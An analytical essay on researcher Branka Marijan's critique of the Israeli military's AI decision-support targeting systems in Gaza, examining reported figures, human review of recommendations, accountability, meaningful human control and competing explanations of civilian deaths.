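# Branka Marijan on AI decision-support targeting systems in the Gaza war

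## The reported Israeli systems and Marijan's writing on them

In the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, the Israeli military used software to help its intelligence staff find buildings and people to attack. The two best-known programs are the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender. Specialists class them as AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets or actions to a person, who formally decides. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts them among the most prominent examples and notes more recent reports that such systems played a central role in US and Israeli operations against Iran.

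Branka Marijan is a senior researcher at Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, and a fellow of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank in Ontario. Marijan has worked on autonomous weapons since 2015 and argues that the Israeli tools endanger civilians even though a human approves each target.

### From surveillance data to a recommended target

The systems use surveillance data. *Algorithmic targeting* (2025), by the Brussels research institute GRIP, lists the sources as drones, satellites, video cameras, intercepted communications and sensors, which Israel has used for decades to watch Gaza and the West Bank. A decision-support system combines this data and searches it for patterns that an analyst would take far longer to find or might miss.

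For a system that rates people, engineers supply records of known members of armed groups, and the algorithm identifies characteristics ("features") those people share. It then looks for the same features in everyone else. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests features such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often.

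Human Rights Watch says the technique is probably positive unlabeled learning, based on a February 2023 presentation by the unit's head of AI. An ordinary classifier trains on confirmed cases of both kinds, which here would mean confirmed militants and confirmed civilians. Positive unlabeled learning uses only confirmed militants and a large pool of people whose status is unconfirmed. A high score therefore means that someone resembles the known militants in the data, without establishing anything the person has done.

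Officers must set a threshold to turn the scores into a target list. If each person *x* has a score *s(x)* and the threshold is *t*, the list is everyone for whom *s(x)* ≥ *t*. Lowering *t* makes the list longer without any new intelligence about anyone, and the people it adds are weaker matches than those already on it.

People then review the recommendation, decide whether to strike and choose how. A decision-support system handles only part of this targeting cycle, which runs from finding a possible target to assessing the result of the strike. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Human Rights Watch has long campaigned for a treaty banning such weapons, but it does not count the Israeli tools among them, because a human makes and carries out the decision to attack separately from the software. Marijan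 and the military disagree mainly about how much that human step is worth.

### The Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

The Gospel was the first of the systems to become widely known. On 2 November 2023 the military announced that it was using the system to "produce targets at a fast pace". On 30 November the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published a much more critical account, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, drawing on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. The Gospel recommends structures as targets: military sites, tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", the military's term for high-rises and public buildings. Several sources said that the military bombs power targets to pressure Hamas through the civilian population. The Gospel's outputs are buildings and Lavender's are people,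 but this common distinction is a little misleading, since a house often became a target because of who lived in it.

The system served a targeting directorate that Israel had set up in 2019 because its air force kept running out of targets. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that this had happened after three weeks of fighting in 2014 and ten days in 2021. According to *Israel's Targeting AI*, an analysis by the London defence institute RUSI, the directorate's job was to build a bank of targets before a war began.

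Lavender became public on 3 April 2024, when the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They said that the system rates almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military needed Lavender after widening the category of people whom the air force could bomb at home. In earlier wars this category included only senior commanders, a few dozen people whom officers could investigate one at a time. After 7 October the military extended it to every operative of Hamas's military wing, including junior ones it had not routinely tracked.

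The officers also said the system mistakenly flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, residents who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that had once been an operative's. One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, told Abraham that the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry whom the source did not regard as militants. If so, some of these errors arose because the algorithm was trained to find people like them.

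"Where's Daddy?" tracks mobile phones to detect when a person already marked as a target has arrived somewhere, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm any other technical detail. People in the war lose phones, swap them and give them to relatives, so an attack can miss the intended person even when the rating behind it was correct.

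All of this testimony is anonymous. The Guardian's report of the same week, McKernan and Davies (2024), *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, relied on officers' accounts that +972 had shared with the newspaper, as Fortune (2024) pointed out, so it is not a second confirmation. The testimony carries weight because the officers had used the systems themselves, several of them agreed on the main points, and some were defending the practice. One senior officer, "B.", expressed more trust in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

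Marijan's *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond* (The Ploughshares Monitor, 2024) begins with the tools used in Operation Guardian of the Walls in May 2021, which Israel called the "world's first AI war". Alchemist analysed incoming data and warned troops in the field of possible attacks. Depth of Wisdom mapped Hamas's tunnels and their depths. The Gospel was already in use, and an application called Pillar of Fire delivered the recommendations to air and ground forces. Of these tools, only the Gospel proposed targets in the sense that is now controversial.

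Marijan then describes Fire Factory as a newer development. It works later in the targeting cycle, calculating ammunition loads and assigning targets to crewed jets and drones.

### Where the figures come from

Four numbers recur in almost everything written about these systems, and they measure less than readers tend to assume.

The contrast between 50 targets a year and 100 a day comes from a 2023 interview with Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, in Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*. Kochavi was describing the entire targeting directorate during the 2021 operation, so the 100 a day was the output of hundreds of officers and soldiers equipped with AI, not of the Gospel alone. He said the military attacked half of those targets, which makes at most about 550 over eleven days. By +972 Magazine's count, Israel struck 1,500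 targets in that operation. On Kochavi's figures, most of these came from somewhere else, presumably the existing target bank. The Gospel reportedly supplied only about 200 of the 1,500.

Kochavi had claimed a much smaller speed-up while still in office. JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’* reports a speech of late 2022 in which he said that the military now produced a year's worth of targets in "a month or two, depending on the arena", which is six to twelve times faster. His later claim, of going from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, is a speed-up of about 730 times. The statements can both be true if one describes routine work on every front and the other a burst of wartime activity in Gaza, but a writer who quotes only the later one gives the most dramatic figure. Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University law lecturer who has served in the Israeli military, gave a separate estimate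 in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. He said that some 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel could suggest around 200 in 10 to 12 days. That is about 17 to 20 targets a day, or 50 to 120 times faster than the officers.

Four of Abraham's six officers gave the figure of 37,000. It is the largest number of people above Lavender's threshold at any one time, not the number of people killed or strikes approved. "B." said the total "changed all the time" because it depended on how broadly the military was defining a Hamas operative that week. Sources in the Gospel investigation said Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, although Lavender was also used to identify members of Islamic Jihad.

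The 20-second review time has the weakest support. It comes from one officer, who reported personally spending roughly that long on each target marked by Lavender before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. Nobody timed a sample of reviews, and the figure does not apply to the Gospel. But other officers described a general rule consistent with it, that they did not have to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the system had picked someone.

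The 90 percent accuracy rate comes from a check that intelligence staff reportedly made about two weeks into the war. They examined by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged, and judged that nine in ten were affiliated with Hamas. The military then approved the sweeping use of the lists. The rate is the system's precision, the share of flagged people whom it flagged correctly. It does not measure how many militants the system missed or what share of all residents it classified correctly. A 10 percent error rate across all 2.3 million residents would be far worse, amounting to 230,000 mistakes.

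Applying the 10 percent error rate to the 37,000 gives 3,700 people wrongly listed, but this holds only if the sample came from a list drawn at the same threshold. "B." recalled that on days without enough targets the military attacked at a lower threshold, where errors would normally be more frequent. It is also unclear what the check counted as an error. Abraham describes it in one place as a test of affiliation with Hamas and in another as a test of membership of its military wing. Because Hamas governed the territory, a person could be affiliated with it without belonging to its military wing. Under the law of armed conflict, only membership of the armed wing or taking a direct part in hostilities makes a person a lawful target.

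### The military's description

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject most of this. In April 2024, the IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives eligible for attack. It also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

On 18 June 2024, the IDF (2024) published a longer statement on the use of data technologies in intelligence processing, which confirmed both systems by name. The military last updated it on 19 October 2026, so the present wording may not be the original. The Gospel, first used operationally in 2021, combines separate datasets and suggests physical objects for an analyst to look into. Lavender organises and links data on operatives of armed groups. Neither may be the sole basis for identifying a target. An analyst must examine the suggestion and its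 sources independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. A third person, an operational commander, then decides whether to strike after weighing the expected civilian harm of that particular attack. "Where's Daddy?" does not appear in the statement.

Much of this can be true alongside the officers' testimony, since the military is setting out its rules and the officers were describing what they did. But official accounts are hard to reconcile with each other on two points. In November 2023 the military credited the Gospel with producing targets, but by June 2024 it said the tools cannot "select or generate targets on their own". The military also denies that any system predicts who is a terrorist, yet in a February 2023 presentation from Unit 8200, a serving officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that had already helped to identify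 Hamas missile commanders. Human Rights Watch believes that this tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The military may mean something narrower by "predict", but it has not explained what.

### Marijan's texts

Marijan's article appeared in the Spring 2024 issue of The Ploughshares Monitor, the institute's magazine. It cites a legal analysis posted on 2 February 2024 and does not mention Lavender, so Marijan probably finished it before the revelations of 3 April. The article discusses the Gospel and the tools of 2021, and does not use the Lavender figures of 37,000 names, 20 seconds and 90 percent. As evidence of hasty review, it cites a remark that a human eye "need not spend a lot of time" on each target. Marijan credits the remark to the Guardian, but it appears in +972's Gospel investigation, which attributes it to a former intelligence officer. The article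 ends by referring readers to Marijan's essay in the Canadian magazine The Walrus, "How Israel is using AI as a weapon of war". Project Ploughshares has also made institutional submissions on military AI, and Marijan has reported the views of interviewees, which are not necessarily Marijan's own.

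## Marijan's case against relying on human approval

In the spring 2024 article in The Ploughshares Monitor, Marijan accepts that analysts review the Israeli systems' recommendations and decide whether to approve them. An Israeli official had said the same before the war, in a Bloomberg report carried by The Japan Times (2023). But Marijan argues that this approval can become little more than a formality. Recommendations arrive faster than people can examine them, reviewers may not know how the software produced them, and people tend to trust a machine's output more than they should (automation bias). When a strike kills the wrong people, it is then hard to establish who is responsible.

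Marijan concedes that outsiders do not know how the reviewers decide or how often they reject a recommendation. The rejection rate would be very useful, although a low rate alone would not prove rubber-stamping, because a good system would also give reviewers little to reject. But if a tenth of the listings were wrong and reviewers rejected one in a hundred, they would be missing at least nine errors in ten. Aviv Kochavi said that the military attacked half of its new targets in 2021, but this does not establish the rejection rate, since an air force can have many reasons not to attack an approved target.

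### Speed and scale

Marijan made the argument about speed most directly in a July 2025 interview with the Anglican Journal (Puddister, 2025, *Project Ploughshares researcher calls for ‘meaningful human control’ over AI-enabled warfare*). Marijan said that reviewers spend about 20 seconds on a recommendation and that some of the systems let Israel go from 50–100 targets a year in Gaza to 50–100 a day.

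Marijan reports both figures more loosely than their sources do. The 20-second figure came from one officer. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) also reports a 20-second review, but for what it calls "time constrained" targets, which may be a different procedure. Marijan's ranges imply an increase of about 180 to 730 times, and only the top of that range matches Kochavi's claim.

With those caveats, reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours. Twenty people could finish in a day and a half. Tal Mimran's estimate for officers working without the software comes to 60 to 120 officer-days per target. At that pace, 37,000 targets would take at least 2.2 million officer-days, or some 6,000 people working every day for a year. Mimran's figure includes finding the targets as well as checking them, so it overstates the time needed for review alone,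 but no military could have built a list of that size without the software.

The 20-second figure does not show that reviewers had no more time to spare. "B.", the officer who gave it, told Abraham about doing "dozens" of these checks a day, and fifty would take about 17 minutes. If a hundred reviewers had divided up the 37,000 names and spent an hour on each, they would have needed about 46 eight-hour days, which is a long time in a war but not impossible. Another officer, who defended the practice, said verification was worth an intelligence officer's time only when the target was a senior commander.

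So the testimony supports a slightly different claim from Marijan's. The software removed the bottleneck in finding names, and commanders then chose to require little checking for junior operatives, though they could have required more. Slowing the software down or hiring more reviewers would help if it produced names faster than people could check them, but neither would help much if the rules required almost no checking.

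Critics have since raised the concern about pace beyond the context of Gaza. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports the same objection from a September hearing in Washington.

Careful review would also not solve the problem of scale. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies often hold back, sometimes because they cannot attack everything. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, argues that a large supply of new targets removes this practical restraint and pushes armies towards the limit of what the law allows. Every target could be lawful and the destruction could still be far greater than before. Shereshevsky, who developed the argument with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, presents it as theory, not an empirical finding.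 As possible remedies, they discuss presuming a strike unlawful if it relied on an AI decision-support system and the civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets.

### What a reviewer has to understand

A reviewer with plenty of time may still not know why the software picked a target. Bloomberg asked an Israeli colonel, "Uri", about this in July 2023. The Jerusalem Post quotes the answer: with neural networks it can be "pretty complicated" to work out how the system reached a result, so Uri was sometimes satisfied with "traceability, not explainability". Traceability means being able to follow which data went into a recommendation and how they were processed. Explainability means knowing why the model gave those data the weight it did. In a system like Lavender, a trace might show that someone shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant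 and had changed phones three times, but it would not explain why this produced a score of 85 rather than 60.

In a 2024 article, Marijan treats the colonel's remark as a concern and argues that if the people approving a target "do not fully understand how the recommendation was determined", their decision should be judged to fall short of international humanitarian law. Marijan adds that current law may not adequately cover AI targeting, so this argument is partly a proposal about what the law should require.

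By July 2025 Marijan's standard was looser. Marijan told Puddister that an operator may not need to understand every artificial "neuron" but must understand how the system functions, what its parameters are and how it could behave in different scenarios. That summer, in Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, Marijan asked, without answering, whether control is meaningful when an operator approves a decision by an opaque network "whose reasoning they cannot grasp".

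The 2024 standard would in practice rule large neural networks out of targeting, because nobody can fully explain an individual output of one. An officer could meet the 2025 standard through training and good test results, without being able to explain any particular score. The 2025 standard is also fairly close to the colonel's own position, since Uri also wanted to understand and monitor the critical parts of the process. Marijan adds that the operator should know in advance where the system is likely to fail. Human Rights Watch goes further in *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), where it calls for both explainability and traceability.

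Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Under Article 50, they must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Israel has not joined the Protocol, but the duty to verify is also part of customary law, which binds every state. Neither article requires commanders to understand how intelligence was produced. They have always depended on informants and analysts whose reasoning they could not inspect, and the law requires them to check the target.

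An analyst can verify a target without knowing how the network scored him, for example by going back to the intercepts and finding separate evidence that he commands a rocket squad. An officer who understands the model perfectly but only listens to a voice for 20 seconds has not verified the target if it was feasible to do more. Marijan's 2024 sentence therefore sets a stricter standard than the law does. But the practice that Abraham's sources describe has a simpler legal problem, because officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence behind the recommendation. The military's published procedure, which includes an independent examination by an analyst, would go much further towards meeting the duty to verify if officers followed it.

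Israel could reply that what is feasible depends on circumstances, and one of Abraham's officers said that war leaves no time to investigate every target. That argument is persuasive when the target is a rocket crew about to fire, but much less so when it is a junior operative at home at night with his family.

Some officers justified the short checks statistically. One source said that if the system was usually right, you could go ahead without being sure it was right about a particular person. An average error rate can help a commander decide whether a tool is worth using, but it cannot settle a doubt about one individual. Proportionality, the duty to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, raises a similar difficulty. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) traces the habit of quantifying such decisions to the Vietnam War and argues that heavy reliance on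 computational models can displace the contextual judgement those decisions need.

### Automation bias or orders?

Marijan attributes reviewers' agreement with the software to automation bias. In the 2025 interview, Marijan gives the example of drivers who follow satellite navigation down roads they should avoid because they assume that Google knows better. Marijan says people overtrust these systems because they think of the output as mathematics.

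This step has the least evidence. Shereshevsky points out that legal and ethical writers often assume automation bias in targeting without testing for it, and overlook the opposite tendency, algorithmic aversion, a reluctance to rely on machines when the stakes are high. In an experiment Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap was widest when many civilians were at risk and disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

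If the Gaza testimony is accurate, though, cognitive bias is not needed to explain the rubber-stamping there. Abraham's sources said that once a sample check had found Lavender 90 percent accurate, they were in effect told to treat its judgement as an order, so an officer who accepted a recommendation was following instructions. "B." described behaviour closer to Marijan's concern. He said officers checked the machine's output for errors at first, but largely stopped once it seemed to be right most of the time. Whether they trusted it too much depends on how much harm a mistake does. An accuracy rate of 90 percent is good enough for choosing a road but may be too low for choosing whom to bomb.

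The remedy depends on the cause, because training and better interfaces might reduce a bias but would do little about an instruction not to look. Nadibaidze, in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*, considers both over-trust and under-trust, and counts targeting doctrine and rules of engagement among the factors that shape how people use these tools. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, link deference to working conditions such as short decision cycles and large numbers of targets.

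"B." claimed to have had "zero added value as a human" beyond stamping approval. The remaining check, on the target's sex, often meant listening to a voice, and it assumed that the armed groups had no women in their military wings. It could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife but not one he had given to his son or brother, and "B." said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind. If a tenth of the names were wrong, an officer checking 50 a day would see about five wrong ones and stop only those where the voice was a woman's.

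People who find a "human in the loop" reassuring probably imagine someone like Stanislav Petrov, as Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. In 1983, Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a computerised warning of an American missile launch was false and did not alert his superiors. Under the routine that "B." described, an officer had almost no information that could have prompted that kind of doubt.

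### Who answers for a mistaken approval

Three months before the war, The Jerusalem Post considered who could face prosecution if an AI error led Israel to kill civilians. The commander of the target bank had a background in intelligence and could hardly answer for a technical failure. The engineers might have caused the error but had no part in the decision to strike. The drone pilot was carrying out a decision that both the system and an intelligence officer had approved. The newspaper found no answer and urged the military to settle the question before such a case arose. It also reported that officials insisted the technology had sharply reduced mistakes.

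In the 2025 interview, Marijan says that operators could not ultimately be held accountable for a system that acted in ways they neither foresaw nor understood. This is a reasonable argument against deploying such systems, but as a rule about blame it would let a military protect its officers by telling them less about how the systems work.

The Canadian lawyer Leah West avoids that result. In a paper that Marijan discusses in Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, West argues that military AI can be compatible with existing law, and that commanders may expose themselves to criminal liability by being willing to depend on it. The fault then lies in relying on a system without adequate grounds, so ignorance is no longer an excuse. This fits the Lavender case well, because if the sample check happened as Abraham's sources say, the military knew in advance that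 about one listing in ten was wrong. Anyone who knew that figure could foresee that some listings would be wrong, even without knowing which ones.

A conviction would still be difficult. Prosecutors generally have to show that the accused meant to attack civilians or knew that they were doing so, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. But a state is responsible for violations by its armed forces whether or not a court can convict any individual. The involvement of private companies further complicates accountability, and Human Rights Watch lists the way militaries license and contract for these systems among the new obstacles.

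### Meaningful human control

The standard Marijan sets against rubber-stamping is meaningful human control. Richard Moyes, the director of the disarmament organisation Article 36, coined the term in the debate on autonomous weapons, and later refined it with the researcher Heather Roff. Marijan's Winter 2024 article lists five things they consider essential:

- predictable and reliable technology
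- transparent systems
- accurate information for users
- the opportunity for timely human action and intervention
- mechanisms for accountability

Marijan also applies the idea to decision-support systems, where a person already makes the formal decision. The conditions there concern the quality of the decision more than the presence of a human. Lavender, as Abraham's sources describe it, does badly on most of them. The shifting threshold made it less predictable than a single accuracy figure suggests, reviewers could approve a name without knowing why it was there, and the phone data were often out of date. Reviewers could intervene, since each strike needed approval, but they had little information to justify a refusal.

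The five conditions give no numbers for how reliable a system must be or how long a review should last, so a military could claim to satisfy them all while using very low standards. Marijan told Puddister that Roff and Moyes were not trying to set limits for states.

Marijan reports that Roff has since raised a different objection. Roff thinks people now use the term for a kind of physical control that nobody expects of weapons in general, which can make older and more harmful weapons look preferable merely because a human pushes the button. Roff would look for control in processes, rules and institutions instead. This barely weakens Marijan's argument about Gaza, where a human did in effect push the button and the question is whether the process behind it was any good.

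The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate care", which Marijan considers vague. West has tried to make it more concrete. Under West's version, commanders would need predictable systems and training beyond the basics, and could not use a system that might break the law, even if going without it put their own troops at greater risk. Marijan also wants limits on which decisions AI may influence at all, and argues that appropriate care in war should centre on protecting civilians, as it centres on the patient in medicine. In 2025 Marijan said that any wording would do if enough states accepted it and it preserved a significant level of human control.

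### Before and after the decision

In 2026 Marijan shifted the emphasis from the moment of approval to what surrounds it. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation after US strikes in Iran revived the debate, Marijan argues that AI influences a decision before the commander starts to make it. The software affects which information comes first, which options look credible and how much time is left to think. Even a commander who weighs the options conscientiously may be choosing from a selection that the system has narrowed. Marijan fears that judgement becomes "procedural rather than genuinely reflective".

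This argument is stronger than the one about automation bias because it does not depend on reviewers trusting the machine too much. Even a sceptical reviewer sees only the people the system has flagged and the evidence it has put forward. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly rejects the comparison between an error-prone human and a more accurate machine, because in practice the two produce each outcome together, often from incomplete or outdated data.

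The same question arose in February 2026 when the AI company Anthropic, in a dispute with the US Department of Defense, refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (Opinio Juris, 2026) objects that this limit seems to make the presence of an authorising human the main safeguard, which may not be enough. Shoker and Dorsey call such company red lines "a remarkably low bar".

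For Marijan, accountability therefore has to begin with the choice of training data, the assumptions in the algorithm and the testing before deployment. It also has to cover the incentives that reward speed and include a rigorous review after each strike. Lavender shows why the early stages matter. If its engineers trained it on employees of the Internal Security Ministry, as one of Abraham's sources said, that decision put many civilians at risk long before any officer saw a name. Even a careful officer could not have undone it in the final 20 seconds, although a real examination of the evidence might have caught some of the resulting errors.

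Marijan therefore argues that commanders and operators need the training, time and authority to reject a system's recommendation, and that governments should disclose more about how they test and monitor these systems. She also says operators, commanders and legal advisers should document their decisions throughout a system's life, in a form that outsiders can review. For Gaza, such records could show how long officers spent on each name, how often they rejected one, and what threshold applied that day.

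## The case for AI targeting and the dispute over civilian harm

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by RUSI analyst Noah Sylvia, criticises how Israel used AI targeting tools but sets out their potential benefits. Israel's surveillance of Gaza produces more material than any staff could sort by hand, and tired analysts make mistakes. Software that finds the relevant footage and intercepts lets an analyst check one kind of evidence against another, such as a face in a drone video against a phone signal. If the model attaches a probability to each identification, commanders can require near certainty before they strike. Planners could also compare how many civilians different bombs would endanger at different times and places, quickly enough to change the plan or call off the attack.

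American officials make a similar case for the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that Palantir built for the US military. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that Maven gives commanders a single display in place of "eight or nine systems". In principle, an officer is more likely to notice that a building is a school if one screen shows everything the military knows about it.

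Defenders also say that people carry out the main checks after the AI produces its output. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, a 2024 post on the law blog Opinio Juris, Elliott cites Tal Mimran and another Israeli academic, Gal Dahan, who call that output "very preliminary" and describe a "target room" where legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine it. Mimran adds that the lawyers and the commander sometimes reject a target and send it back, but does not say how often. The Israeli military likewise told The National that "the human in the chain" has to create the target. An Israeli officer told the newspaper that people make mistakes under the stress of combat, but called the idea that AI was killing lots of innocent people "fantastical".

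Brian Cox, a former US military lawyer, gave the fullest legal defence in a reply beneath Elliott's post. Cox had reviewed thousands of target files, and several times his objections stopped strikes that would have killed civilians. But he regards a lawyer's review of every file as good practice, not a legal requirement, because well-trained commanders can apply the law themselves. He also points out that finding a target and estimating the harm to bystanders are separate steps, so using a fast tool to find targets does not show that anyone skipped the estimate. Cox distrusts anonymous testimony and finds it just as reasonable to conclude that Israel used the technology to comply with the law and reduce the risk to civilians.

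Elliott doubts that careful review was possible at the start of the war. The Israeli air force announced that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Mimran said the responsible command had no more than about 50 lawyers, and Elliott guesses from this that ten were reviewing targets at any one time. If they reviewed every target, they would have had about 17 minutes for each. Officers had probably validated some of the targets before the war, and Cox would say that urgent ones need no formal review. Elliott replies that Israel had no troops to protect in Gaza on 8 October, and that it is hard to believe there were 3,600 active rocket sites.

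### Marijan's reply

Marijan answers the defenders by asking, in The Ploughshares Monitor, why so many civilians have died in Gaza if the systems are so advanced and precise. Marijan allows for "several possible answers" but finds it increasingly convincing that the technology "does not live up to the hype". Tools that perform well in a laboratory do much worse in a real war, particularly in a densely populated area. Marijan's earlier example is the 2021 operation, which killed about 243 Palestinians and wounded 1,910 even though Israel was already using the Gospel. Israel said that more than 100 of the dead were Hamas operatives and blamed Hamas's own rockets for the other casualties.

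This is a good reply to anyone who claims that AI will spare civilians by itself. It is much weaker as evidence that AI caused the deaths, because it does not compare the war with what the military would have done without the software. The 2021 example is even evidence against that claim. That operation killed about 22 people a day, while The National's figure of 57,570 deaths by July 2025 averages about 90 a day over 21 months. Israel had the Gospel in both wars, so something else must explain much of the difference. Lavender may explain part of it, but the military also changed its rules.

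### Competing explanations

Strikes can kill civilians who are mistaken for targets or who are near the target, and a simple calculation helps to separate these causes. Suppose a military carries out *N* strikes on individuals, aims a share *e* of them at the wrong person, and kills an average of *b* bystanders per strike. If every strike kills the person it was aimed at, *N*(*e* + *b*) civilians die. With *e* at 10 percent and *b* at 3, a thousand strikes kill 3,100 civilians. Perfect identification would prevent the 100 mistaken strikes and reduce civilian deaths by 13 percent, to 2,700. Halving the number of bystanders killed per strike instead would reduce civilian deaths by 48 percent, to 1,600. The value of 3 is only an illustration, but accurate identification matters less than one might expect whenever each strike kills several bystanders.

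The main evidence that the software was inaccurate is the reported 10 percent error rate. Even if the military had killed all 3,700 people whom that rate implies Lavender wrongly listed, they would make up only about a tenth of the civilian dead. (The National's total includes up to 20,000 combatants, which leaves at least 37,570 civilians.) Counting the families who died with them would raise the share. The National also reports that officers accepted 80 percent confidence in a target, but this means one error in five only if the system's confidence scores match how often it is right. Emelie Andersin, in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, describes facial recognition as another possible source of error. Poor light, movement and awkward camera angles make false matches more likely, and whistleblowers said that cameras at Gaza's checkpoints had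 flagged civilians as wanted militants. It is not clear whether those matches reached Lavender.

AI most plausibly raised the death toll by increasing the number of targets. Israel said it had hit 15,000 targets by the 35th day of the war, about twice as many as in the 51 days of the 2014 war and nearly three times as many per day. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the software also made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate decisions that the military could defend in law.

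Anadolu Ajansı's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını* (2026), a Turkish summary of the article, recounts that the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told an early cabinet meeting after 48 hours that the military had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi answered that these were the approved targets, and Netanyahu replied that he did not care about targets and wanted the buildings flattened.

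If the government would have ordered the same bombing without AI, the software mostly served as a justification. If a shortage of approved targets was holding the air force back, the software removed the practical restraint that Shereshevsky describes, and people died who would otherwise have lived. Halevi's answer supports the second reading. But Sylvia told The National that Israel had built a bank of tens of thousands of targets before the war, which would have made a shortage less pressing.

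Sylvia concludes that Israel used AI "not to refine targeting, but to expand and expedite its target cycle". The evidence is the large number of strikes, the reports of cursory review, and the lack of any sign that the military was learning from its mistakes. Sylvia concedes that nobody outside can verify the reporting without access to the systems. This explanation differs from Marijan's, which is that the technology fell short of its promise. In Sylvia's account, the technology could have made targeting more careful, but commanders wanted to produce more targets more quickly.

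Commanders also decided how many civilians a strike could kill. According to Abraham's sources, the military allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and more than 100 for a senior commander. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites a New York Times investigation that found Israel had raised the usual limit from 10 to 20 and allowed more than 100 case by case. These figures are upper limits and don't show how many civilians died in an average strike. If the military had killed 15 bystanders for each of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list, 555,000 would have died, about a quarter of Gaza's population.

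A military can set such limits on civilian deaths without AI, and the United States used a similar cut-off in Iraq and Afghanistan. The legal rule of proportionality sets no number. Olivia Flasch, a lawyer who has advised the UN, told The National that killing a "mastermind" whose death would probably end the war would be a high military advantage, but did not say the same of rank-and-file fighters. A standing allowance of 15 civilians for each junior militant is therefore very hard to defend, and it became far more dangerous once software could generate thousands of such targets.

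Strikes on homes endanger more bystanders even when the target is correctly identified. Mohsen Obeid told The National that a bomb killed his parents and three sisters in May 2024, less than three minutes after two young men had entered their building. A neighbour presumed that the men were militants, and the newspaper was almost certain that AI had flagged them. If the neighbour was right, better identification would not have saved the family. "Where's Daddy?" makes such attacks easier, but officers still choose to strike a target at home rather than elsewhere.

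The choice of bomb also affects civilian harm. The military often points out that it uses precision munitions, but precision means only that a bomb is likely to land where the crew aims it. Sylvia gives the example of the 2,000-pound GBU-31, which can hit its aim point and still kill people hundreds of metres away. Sylvia attributes the use of large bombs partly to their price, and the preference for air strikes over ground raids to Israel's wish to protect its soldiers. Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett add in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) that accurate weapons have not solved the problem of misidentified targets.

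Marijan's 2024 article discusses flawed technology, hasty review and dense urban areas, but not attacks on private homes, the limits on expected civilian deaths, or the size of the bombs, so it cannot show how much any of these last three contributed to civilian harm. Most plausibly, the software gave the military many more people to attack, while the military's rules and weapons largely determined how many others died with them.

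### What the casualty figures can show

In a joint investigation published in August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call estimated that 83 percent of the people killed by May 2025 were civilians. The reporters obtained figures from a classified Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. They counted the rest of the roughly 53,000 deaths recorded by Gaza's health authorities as civilian. The Israeli military told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect but did not specify which ones.

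The method probably overstates the civilian share somewhat, because it treats any fighter Israel could not name as a civilian. Bodies still under the rubble could make the true share higher or lower. The National's upper figure of 20,000 combatants gives a civilian share of about 65 percent. The number of children killed provides a check that depends less on how anyone classifies adult men. Andersin cites UN figures of at least 64,656 dead, including more than 18,000 children, or about 28 percent.

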